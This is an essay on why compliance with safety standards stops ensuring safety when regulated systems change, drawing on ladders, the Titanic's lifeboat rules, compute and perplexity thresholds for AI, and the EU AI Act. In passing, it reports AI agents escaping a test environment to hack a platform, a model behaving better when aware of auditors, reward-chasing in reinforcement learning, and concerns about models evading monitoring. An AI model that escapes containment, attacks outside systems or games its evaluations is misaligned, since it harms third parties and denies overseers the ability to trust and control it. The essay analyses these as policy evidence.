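# Protocol brittleness under ontology shift: how compliance comes apart from safety

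## What a safety standard promises, and what an ontology shift does to it

A safety standard is a written set of requirements, legal or voluntary, against which someone can check a product, system or organisation. Standards exist for ladders, ships, aircraft, medical devices and AI systems. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as a document that is based on consensus, approved by a recognised body and gives rules "for common and repeated use". Much of a standard's value comes from this repeated use, because people who understand a danger can work out once how to prevent it, and thousands of makers and inspectors who may understand it less well can then apply the result. The word also covers the binding rules of legislatures and safety authorities, which do the same job.

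Compliance means meeting the written requirements, whatever effect that has on safety. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing compliance. Electropedia defines it as a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. It includes testing, inspection and certification, and either the maker or an outside body may carry it out.

Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry for electrical energy storage systems, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, but leaves which risks are intolerable to be decided case by case. An inspector can establish that a product complies with a standard, but can infer from this that the product is safe only while the standard's requirements match the dangers.

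### From category to safety

Suppose a standard for portable ladders requires every model to carry 150 kg without damage. A laboratory loads some samples, they hold, and the maker receives a certificate. A buyer who sees the certificate concludes that the ladder is safe to climb. The standard sets a requirement (the load) for a category (portable ladders), the laboratory supplies evidence that the ladder meets it, and the buyer infers safety from that evidence. The laboratory can be quite certain of its result and still know little about whether the ladder is safe, because the buyer's inference depends on the standard's writers having been right that ladders hurt people mainly by breaking.

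European product law gives part of this inference legal force. A statute sets essential requirements in general terms, and a harmonised standard fills in the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, manufacturers can use it to show that a product meets the essential requirements, as the British government's guidance *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025) explains. The product is then presumed to conform, but only with the requirements the standard aims to cover. *Presumption of conformity*, a page by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, warns that even a standard listed in the Journal may leave out necessary aspects.

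The EU's AI Act goes further and covers products that comply but are still dangerous. Under *Article 82*, as published by the European Commission, a national authority may find that a high-risk AI system (a class with heavier duties under the Act) meets the Act's requirements and still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must then require the operator to remove the risk. An international review of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification likewise remarked that compliance does not ensure safety.

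### Ontology shift

A rule's ontology is the set of categories it uses to describe the world, such as "vessel over 10,000 tons", "driver" or "portable ladder". An ontology shift is a change in the regulated system after which those categories no longer pick out what matters for safety. This would happen if ladder makers moved from rigid rails to telescopic ones, which slide into each other for storage. A telescopic ladder is still a portable ladder, and it carries the 150 kg with its locks engaged. But it can slide shut and hurt its user if a lock fails to catch, a danger that a rigid ladder hardly poses. The laboratory's result and the certificate are still correct, but the buyer can no longer conclude from them that the ladder is safe. Protocol brittleness is the tendency of a fixed procedure to lose its protective effect in this way, often without any sign.

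The idea goes back to a problem de Blanc (2011) raised in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. If an agent's goal refers to entities in its model of the world, the goal may be undefined once the agent replaces that model. For example, suppose an agent's goal is to hold a temperature, and the goal is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has no obvious way to evaluate a state of the world.

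With a safety rule, the world changes while the rule's description of it stays the same, which is the reverse of what happens to de Blanc's agent. The change also doesn't force anyone to stop. The agent cannot plan until it has translated its goal into its new description, but inspectors can keep load-testing ladders for years under the old one.

### How harm grows under an unchanged certificate

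The IEC defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A small model is enough to show what a shift does to risk. Among systems that comply with a standard, expected harm is

H = Σ hᵢ (1 − cᵢ)

where the sum runs over all hazards i, hᵢ is how often hazard i arises, and cᵢ is the share of those occurrences that the standard prevents. The model counts every accident as equally bad. To drop that simplification, one would multiply each term by a severity.

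Take some invented figures for the rigid ladder. Hazard A, breaking under load, would arise 0.01 times per ladder per year, and the standard prevents 99% of cases. Hazard B, sliding or folding shut, arises 0.00001 times, and no requirement addresses it. Then

H = 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.00001 × 1 = 0.00011

or 11 accidents a year for every 100,000 ladders. The redesign leaves hazard A alone and raises hazard B to 0.01:

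H = 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0101

That is 1,010 accidents for the same number of ladders, about 92 times as many, and every ladder has the certificate it had before.

If every maker of rigid ladders had ignored the standard, so that nothing prevented breakage, harm would have been 0.01001. The telescopic ladders cause slightly more harm than that, even though they all comply. Suppose the committee responds to the accidents by perfecting the load test, so that it prevents 100% of breakages instead of 99%. This would have removed 91% of the remaining harm before the redesign, but removes only 1% after it.

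The sum can grow because an unlisted hazard rises, or because the share prevented falls while the hazard stays the same. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Favaretto Salvador, 2026) discusses a New York rule that drivers must keep at least one hand on the wheel so that they can react quickly. In a car that steers itself, a person can obey the rule and prevent no collisions. A requirement may also stop increasing while the danger keeps growing, as the British lifeboat table did for ships the size of the Titanic. If a redesign takes a system out of the category a standard covers, every cᵢ for that standard drops to zero, though nobody has broken a rule.

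A regulator would most like to know the new value of hB, but usually nobody knows it, because laboratories measure what the standard lists.

### Non-compliance, weak enforcement and gaming

Accidents also happen because people break good rules, and these need a different remedy from accidents that happen even when people comply. Suppose one rigid ladder in ten does not comply and has no protection against breaking. Average harm is then 0.0011, ten times the figure under full compliance, so strict enforcement can remove nine tenths of it. If the same share of telescopic ladders does not comply, average harm is 0.01109, and perfect enforcement lowers it to 0.0101, a reduction of about 9%. Weak enforcement is one reason non-compliance persists, but it doesn't explain harm from ladders that comply.

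Gaming is closer to ontology shift, and people confuse the two more easily. Most rules work through a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the danger, such as the 150 kg load in the ladder test. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. A ladder maker who reinforces only the rung where the laboratory places the weight is gaming the test. The score stays high, but its connection with sturdiness weakens because the maker has targeted the score.

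Makers of telescopic ladders may simply want a ladder that fits in a car, without designing it around the safety test. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007), a study of how law copes with technical change, makes a similar distinction. A lawyer who invents a tax loophole is deliberately trying to make the tax provisions miss their target, while railways, in vitro fertilisation and the Internet were developed for reasons unrelated to evading law. Surprise inspections and secret test conditions work against people who design for the test, but they do little about a design whose makers never considered it.

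In practice the causes mix. A redesign may open a gap without any intent to evade the rule, but competitors who notice that the new type escapes a costly requirement then have a second reason to copy it, so the shift spreads faster than it would on the invention's merits alone. Gaming can also cause a shift, once designs that sit just outside a category have become the normal product. Non-compliance may even be a symptom of a shift. Favaretto Salvador observes that obedience and enforcement tend to decay when a rule has lost its purpose or has begun to do harm. An authority that sees violations rising might ask whether the people involved still have a reason to think the rule protects anyone.

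### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers studied the weakness of categories long before anyone wrote about artificial agents. The best-known example is in Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). A rule forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes is open to argument. Hart argues that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, and that new inventions keep adding to the penumbra. Since a roller skate does not come with a legal label, someone has to decide how to classify it and take responsibility for the consequences.

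Hart also described a judge who avoids the decision. The judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out a few of its features (normal use on land, room for a person, self-propulsion) and treats them as necessary and sufficient in every case. An electric toy car then counts as a vehicle and a bicycle does not. Hart treats this as a fault, but it is ordinary practice in technical standards, whose writers define a category by a few measurable features so that an inspector need not exercise judgment. They have decent reasons for doing so. Bennett Moses points out that a rule-maker may accept a looser fit with the goal in exchange for a rule that is easy to understand and apply.

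Hart places the problem at the edges of a category, but Lon Fuller, his opponent in the debate, disagreed. Schauer (2008) writes in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller claimed a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a truck used in war that citizens wanted to set up in the park as a memorial. The truck is undeniably a vehicle, but it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out.

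The truck is the more instructive example for safety standards. A warden who sees roller skates hesitates over how to classify them, and that hesitation is useful because it leads to a question. The telescopic ladder causes no hesitation because everyone agrees that it is a ladder, and this classification hides the new danger.

Whether better drafting could prevent this depends on what one means by "open texture", the usual name for this feature of language. Bennett Moses distinguishes two meanings. Hart meant vagueness that a careful lawmaker can reduce, for instance by listing what counts as a vehicle. Friedrich Waismann, the philosopher who first used the term, meant that no wording can rule out future doubt. We know what a finch is, for example, but if one spontaneously exploded, we would doubt whether it was a finch. When an invention was unforeseeable at the time of writing, the resulting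 misfit is of Waismann's kind, so the drafters made no mistake and more care would not have helped.

### Four problems, and the ones that leave compliance intact

Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow technical change into four types: a need for new rules, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, rules that now cover too much or too little, and obsolete rules. The list also helps identify where everyone can comply with a safety standard while protection declines, although it was not designed for safety standards.

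Complying with existing rules may not keep people safe when new rules are needed. Nineteenth-century railways brought new physical dangers to their workers and to the towns along the line, and a company could obey every law in force while still exposing people to all the dangers that no law yet addressed. In the harm model, these are hazards with c = 0.

Uncertainty about which category applies has a different effect. Courts had to decide whether software is a product or a service, and the answer determined whether a victim injured by an error in a medical program had to prove negligence. Until such a question is settled, nobody can say with confidence who complies, and the uncertainty attracts lawyers and reformers. Safety can decline while compliance stays intact only later, if whoever settles the question picks the category with weaker protection.

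A rule's scope can be wrong in two ways. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers conduct that has nothing to do with its goal. For example, a rule against driving through a park would keep out an imaginary "bubble car" that makes no noise and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Over-inclusion is mostly a nuisance, though it can keep a safer design off the market. A rule is under-inclusive when it misses conduct that its goal plainly concerns. Bennett Moses imagines a noisy, polluting "hover car" that flies over the park and so doesn't break the rule against driving through it.

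American law on railway accidents is a real case of bad scope, and people died under it. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that railway workers assumed the risks of their job, partly on the reasoning that bearing those risks would make them careful. Then inventors produced power brakes and automatic couplers, and preventing accidents came to depend largely on the companies. The law gave them little incentive to buy the new equipment. Of the 94,787 new freight cars of 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes, and about a third had automatic couplers. In 1893 Congress made such equipment compulsory and barred companies that went without it from arguing that injured workers had assumed the risk. The inventions had made the old rule's premise false without making railways more dangerous, so companies could obey the law in full while their workers went without protection that was available to buy.

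A rule can become obsolete in several ways. Sometimes people abandon the regulated conduct for something else that does the same harm. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to compensate American copyright owners for digital copying, but it dealt with digital tape. Copying has since moved to the Internet, so even perfect compliance with the Act now achieves very little. Sometimes the reason for a rule disappears, which may be harmless. And sometimes a rule becomes too costly to enforce, as when radar detectors help speeding drivers escape the police. This last case is a failure of enforcement, because people stop complying with the rule.

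Favaretto Salvador makes this distinction explicit in a review of 62 works on legal obsolescence published between 1930 and 2024. The review identifies four ways in which changed circumstances defeat a rule: people become less likely to obey it, the link between its means and its ends weakens, its purpose expires, or its continued operation does harm that nobody foresaw. The weakened link is the closest match to an ontology shift, and the example is American wiretapping law, which protected private communications in transit. The Secret Service seized a computer that ran an electronic bulletin board, then read and deleted e-mails stored on it. A court found no violation because the messages were in storage at the time, so the agents had complied with the law without preserving the privacy it existed to protect.

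That case concerned privacy, but it has the same structure as the ladder example. The review is of limited use for safety work because it classifies cases that legal scholars had already labelled obsolete and offers no indicator a regulator could use to measure a weakening link in advance. It also finds that the diagnosis depends on what the evaluator takes a rule's purpose to be. This seems to be less of a problem for safety standards than for most law, since few people dispute that a ladder standard exists to prevent injuries. They may still disagree about how many injuries are tolerable, which a certificate does not specify.

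## Thresholds on a quantity that stops tracking the danger

Many standards tie their requirements to a number that an inspector can read off a document. For example, a larger ship must carry more lifeboats, and a company must notify a regulator if it trains an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. Rule-writers trust the number as a proxy for danger because the two rise and fall together in the systems they know.

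If a rule sets the required protection by a system's size, and its scale ends at some maximum, a far larger system needs only the protection required at that maximum, however many people it endangers. The rule can also require too little when a new design is more dangerous than older ones of the same size. British lifeboat rules failed mainly because ships outgrew the scale. Limits on the computing power that goes into AI models are at risk of failing mainly because the same amount now yields a more capable model.

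### The lifeboat table of 1894

British lifeboat rules had failed to keep up with larger ships once before. Under the Passengers Act of 1855, no emigrant ship had to carry boats for more than 216 people. In 1886 three officers of the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for merchant shipping, pointed out that a ship with 1,000 passengers and 200 crew could legally sail with boats for 18% of them. They recommended doubling the boats and inducing owners to add rafts and collapsible boats until there was room for everyone.

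The table that the Board issued in March 1894 also had a ceiling. It used gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, and took no account of the number of people on board. As the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Board of Trade's Administration*, explains, the requirement rose with tonnage up to a last row for ships of "10,000 and upwards". Those ships needed 16 boats under davits (the cranes that lower boats into the water), with a total volume of 5,500 cubic feet. If these boats could not hold everyone, a large emigrant ship had to carry extra boats or rafts with three quarters of that volume again:

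5,500 + ¾ × 5,500 = 9,625 cubic feet

At ten cubic feet per person, this is room for 962 people. The largest emigrant steamer then afloat, the Lucania, measured 12,952 tons, so the tonnage in the last row was close to that of the largest ships in the fleet.

The Titanic measured 46,328 tons and fell into the same row. Its boats had room for 1,178 people, more than the rules required, but 2,201 were aboard when it sank in April 1912, and it could lawfully have carried 3,547. The legal minimum covered 27% of that number. Tonnage was a crude proxy for the number of people aboard, but most of the shortfall arose because the scale stopped at 10,000 tons. If the required volume had kept rising in proportion to tonnage above that point, the minimum would have been about 4,460 places, more than enough for a full ship.

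Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry that he had considered the table from time to time and deliberately left it unchanged. He thought Atlantic passenger ships were the safest mode of travel in the world, and saw no reason for a government department to regulate a trade with a clean record. He added that bigger ships were stronger and had better watertight compartments. In his experience, 16 boats plus the supplementary ones were as many as a crew could launch quickly and stow without cluttering the decks, and more boats would have required extra sailors with no other work to do. He also noted that the shipping companies had agreed on routes that lowered the risk of collision, ice and fog, that they had begun to install wireless telegraphy in 1901, and that owners were already providing more boats than the scale required.

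Lord Mersey, the judge who led the inquiry, saw "much force" in this explanation but did not accept it as a justification for the delay. He reasoned that boats adequate for ships of 10,000 tons in 1894 could not still be adequate for ships of 45,000 tons in 1910. He also pointed out that some owners exceeded the minimum because they recognised it was too low. Chalmers had concluded from owners exceeding the minimum that the state could refrain from intervening.

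Mersey's reading seems sounder. When responsible owners far exceed a minimum, it constrains only the other owners, who are the ones the rule is for. The clean record was also weaker evidence than Chalmers supposed. It came largely from smaller ships, and it showed how rarely liners met with disaster but gave little indication of how many people would die when a very large one did.

### The revision of 1911

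The Board had begun to revise the table before the disaster. Members of Parliament asked in November 1910 about the boats on the Olympic, the Titanic's sister ship, and in February 1911 about the age of the regulations. The Board then asked its principal officers in Liverpool, London and Glasgow for new scales, and all three suggested a large increase. Its principal ship surveyor, a Mr Archer, drew up a stricter scale than any of theirs. It required 24,937 cubic feet of lifeboat space for a ship of the Titanic's size, enough for everyone aboard when the Titanic sank, though not for a full ship.

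The Board next consulted its Merchant Shipping Advisory Committee, which adopted a subcommittee's report in the summer of 1911. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry reprinted it in *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*. The subcommittee wrote that passenger numbers do not necessarily grow in proportion to tonnage, particularly above 10,000 tons, and that tonnage has no fixed relation to the deck space available for boats. It still used tonnage as the measure, adding rows up to "45,000 and upwards", where the basic volume was 8,300 cubic feet. Adding three quarters of that volume brought the requirement to 14,525 cubic feet, or 1,452 places, half as many again as under the old rules.

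The same report proposed widening an exemption. Under the existing Rule 12, a ship with efficient watertight compartments needed only half of the additional boats and rafts. The subcommittee wanted to excuse such a ship from all of them if it had wireless. The Titanic had wireless, and Mersey thought its compartments would probably have qualified. If they had, the law would have required only 8,300 cubic feet of boat space, enough for 830 people.

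| Rules for a ship of the Titanic's size | Places required | Places required with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| In force since 1894 | 962 | 756 |
| Archer's draft, February 1911 | 2,493 | 1,750 |
| Advisory committee, July 1911 | 1,452 | 830 |

So a revision that extended the table would have allowed the Titanic to sail with fewer than the 962 lifeboat places the law actually required. The old exemption would have allowed even fewer, but shipowners hardly ever used it, and the Titanic's owners never applied for it. The new exemption would have been more tempting because it reduced the requirement for a ship of this size by 622 places, compared with 206 under the old one.

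The exemption was based on the idea that a well-built ship would be its own lifeboat. Archer held this view in 1911 and wanted to reward owners for buoyancy by relaxing the rules on boats, but he told the inquiry that he had changed his mind since the disaster and would abolish Rule 12. Good compartments make a sinking less likely, but if they fail, just as many people need a place in a boat.

The recommendations never took effect. The Board first wanted to settle a question about the proportions of lifeboats, and the experiments took months. Its reply to the committee called for a thorough revision and was dated 16 April 1912, the day after the Titanic sank. Mersey was satisfied that the Board's staff had received instructions some days earlier to prepare the reply.

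Regulators who update the numbers inside an old category can therefore reduce protection. The new table raised the required volume by half, so anyone comparing it with the old one would have thought it stricter. But an exemption allowed ships to carry fewer boats if they had features that the committee believed made large ships safe.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

For AI models, the nearest counterpart to tonnage is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a thousand such chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

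The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks) poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced "frontier" models, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, as does New York's RAISE Act, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The Commission may change its threshold, and SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions.

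Regulators chose compute largely because developers can estimate it before training begins. It is also easy to calculate, and the firms that rent out chips can help verify it without seeing trade secrets. There was also reason to think it tracked risk. Researchers had found that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, a pattern known as "scaling laws", and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and more people come to depend on them. Heim and Koessler add that a developer who cuts compute to escape a threshold will generally get a weaker model, and that a compute threshold spares small firms because compute is expensive.

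In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler thought that Hooker neglected the purpose of the thresholds, but they conceded that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. They expected this change to be gradual.

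Compute thresholds have more trouble accounting for improvements made after the main training run, known as pre-training. Developers then refine a model with further training on selected examples or on feedback. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such refinements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would, while fine-tuning usually uses around 1% of the compute of pre-training. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training is just under the EU's line. Refinement that adds 1% brings the total to 9.09 × 10^24, still under the line, but the model may now perform like one with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper figure is above California's line as well. A recital in the AI Act calls for counting this later compute, whereas Heim and Koessler would leave it out because it is small and impractical to measure. The choice makes no difference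 in this example, because the added compute is too small to bring the total over the EU's line.

A model can also perform better by using more compute when it runs. Many current models work through a problem in steps before they answer, which takes extra operations but often produces a better result. A regulator cannot simply add these operations to the training total, because the amount of training compute they are equivalent to may vary by task, according to a footnote in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

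Distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, raises a similar accounting problem. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. The AI Act's recital counts compute used to generate synthetic data, which plausibly includes producing the teacher's outputs, but it is unclear whether the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher also counts.

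Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only has to work as a first filter. Heim and Koessler argue that crossing it should bring a model to the regulator's attention and trigger evaluations, whose results should determine which safety measures the model needs. Direct tests of capability track risk better, but nobody can run them on a model that does not exist yet. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* likewise attributes the popularity of these thresholds to how easily they identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly.

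Using compute as a first filter before more accurate tests is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, because an unnecessary evaluation only takes some time and money before the model is cleared. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the tests that could correct the filter's mistake. The strength of this defence depends on how many capable models fall below the threshold.

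### Capable models below the line

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* attributes the same disclosure to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit its own pace. He thinks compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but that much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training, so the total for one run is less informative than it used to be.

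In 2024, a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP seemed likely to cover every frontier model before long, and perhaps too many others. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer who starts at 10^25 FLOP passes 10^26 in about twenty months.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That would bring some of the missing models back into scope, but McCandlish gave no figures for individual models, so it is unclear how many would still fall below it. It is also not obvious that the threshold should stay low. As algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, more small developers cross any fixed threshold, which Heim and Koessler saw as a reason to raise it over time. A lower threshold also doesn't account for gains from refinement or from compute at run time.

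The gap matters more in California than SB 53's modest duties might suggest. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law has companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, partly so that legislators can learn what stricter rules should contain. If the law misses capable models, legislators lose some of that evidence.

Like its compute threshold, SB 53's reporting threshold has missed something important. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state took the position that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked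 the state to require companies to monitor models for such incidents during training and evaluation. The recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November go further. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they include independent testing at every stage of a model's development and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would apply to what a model is doing, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

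### A cap on perplexity

Compute measures what a developer puts into training. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based on what comes out of pre-training. The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the average error, or loss, is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure, on average, as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens.

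In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the losses of the company's models on its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The essay gives no figure for the first limit.

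OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built on this on 30 November by proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, with perplexity as one of several measures. They also said that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September and that this had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common limits would let a company be cautious without falling behind.

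Perplexity captures algorithmic progress that compute does not, because a better algorithm lowers the loss even when the number of operations stays the same. But it misses everything that happens after pre-training, as Pachocki acknowledges. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although its models improved greatly.

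Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the essay, published Anthropic's own losses in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives the figures:

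| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

Kaplan's next objection is an instance of Goodhart's law. Under a cap, developers would want their loss to look high, and they could easily do this, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the company would sacrifice nothing. Making a finished model look weaker on a broad capability index is harder, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie about it.

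The remaining drawback, according to Kaplan, is that a cap would probably push developers towards smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, in which a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He cites automated audits of four recent Claude models, where the score for misaligned behaviour falls from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is thin, as Kaplan admits. The largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may simply have behaved better for the auditors.

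Kaplan's figures for past models are hard to dispute. But Pachocki worries mainly about abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and a capability index built from existing benchmarks cannot measure those either. The two also weigh the dangers differently. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the AI models that monitor them to improve too, and considers unchecked reinforcement learning the greater risk.

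Even if the companies agreed on that, they would have trouble agreeing on a number. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have similar capability scores, 179.4 and 176.4, but their losses, 0.237 and 0.761, were measured on different texts and are not comparable. Pachocki also notes that text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, which sets a minimum loss, and nobody knows what that minimum is. As models approach it, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would permit bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

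Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add post-training capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with access similar to employees' would examine unreleased models, and a developer would wait a while before using a new model to help build the next. But most of these checks need a finished model, so they cannot replace a figure that a developer can estimate before training starts.

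## Legal categories that no longer fit the system

Most rules classify systems by kind rather than by a numerical threshold. To learn its duties, a manufacturer must establish whether its product is, for example, a toy, a medical device or a passenger ship. That category determines the tests, the paperwork and the responsible authority.

In simplified form, the duties that apply to a system s are

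D(s) = D(k₁) ∪ D(k₂) ∪ …

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the classes s belongs to. A system in several classes collects the duties of each, even where they overlap or conflict. A system in no class has no duties. And a system that changes after approval keeps the duties of its old class until someone reclassifies it. European law on AI has trouble with each of these cases.

### Classification by purpose

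The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. A system's risk level depended mainly on its purpose, so software for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not.

The final Act keeps this scheme. A system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside body's approval, such as a medical device, or if it helps keep such a product safe. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and show that the system is accurate and robust. For most other systems,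 the Act requires little more than telling people they are dealing with AI.

"Intended purpose" means the use the provider has in mind, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider's own description therefore largely determines the system's class, which works well for a product that does one job. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could suggest a diagnosis, write a poem or produce software with the same model, so its purpose was no longer a useful way to classify it.

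The Parliament and the Council, which were still working on the text, added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. Its duties apply no matter what people use a model for. The developer must document the model, respect copyright in training and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk, which the Act identifies partly by training compute, have further duties.

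### Whether broader wording would have been enough

Critics of "future-proof" law see this episode as evidence against it. In their view, broad wording can cover new versions of something the law already classifies, such as a better hiring tool. But ChatGPT did not fit the assumption that each system has a purpose by which to classify it, and even a generous reading of "purpose" could not make it fit. The drafters had already chosen functional categories over technical ones, and that hadn't helped. The critics add that the EU was lucky not to have adopted the Act before November 2022, because the old structure would then have been law by the time general-purpose models became commercially important.

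Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) defend technology-neutral definitions in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They argue that the legislature defined an AI system by its functions so that the definition would not need updating whenever designs changed. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is machine-based, operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition covers neural networks and chatbots without naming them.

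The two sides are mostly talking about different steps. The definition determines whether the Act applies, and the classes determine what it requires. Nobody seriously doubted that ChatGPT was an AI system, but it didn't fit naturally into any of the classes. A broad definition can bring an unforeseen system under a law that has no suitable duties for it.

The Act still classifies systems by purpose, so the critics go too far when they describe the new chapter as a replacement of the Act's architecture. The European Commission has since found a way to apply this classification to general-purpose systems. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing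 promotes those uses. Purpose can therefore be interpreted more broadly than the critics allow.

This reading is rather awkward, though, because it puts a general assistant in the same class as a dedicated hiring tool by default, but lets the provider get it out largely by rewriting documents. It also doesn't cover a company that sells only a model for others to build on, although that company knows most about how the model was trained and the new chapter does cover it. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually read the Act differently.

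The Act has proved easier to change after adoption than the critics feared. In May 2026, about six months after the Commission's proposal, the Council and the Parliament adopted an amendment that postponed deadlines and added prohibitions. But many companies and governments wanted more time to comply, and it is less clear that the EU could have rebuilt the Act's basic structure as quickly.

### A hiring agent and a coding agent

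An AI agent is a system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with external tools, such as an email account or a database, with limited human involvement. Neither the AI Act nor its draft harmonised standards have a category for agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act's general definition of an AI system covers agents anyway, because they satisfy every element of Article 3(1). The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the same position, but describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary.

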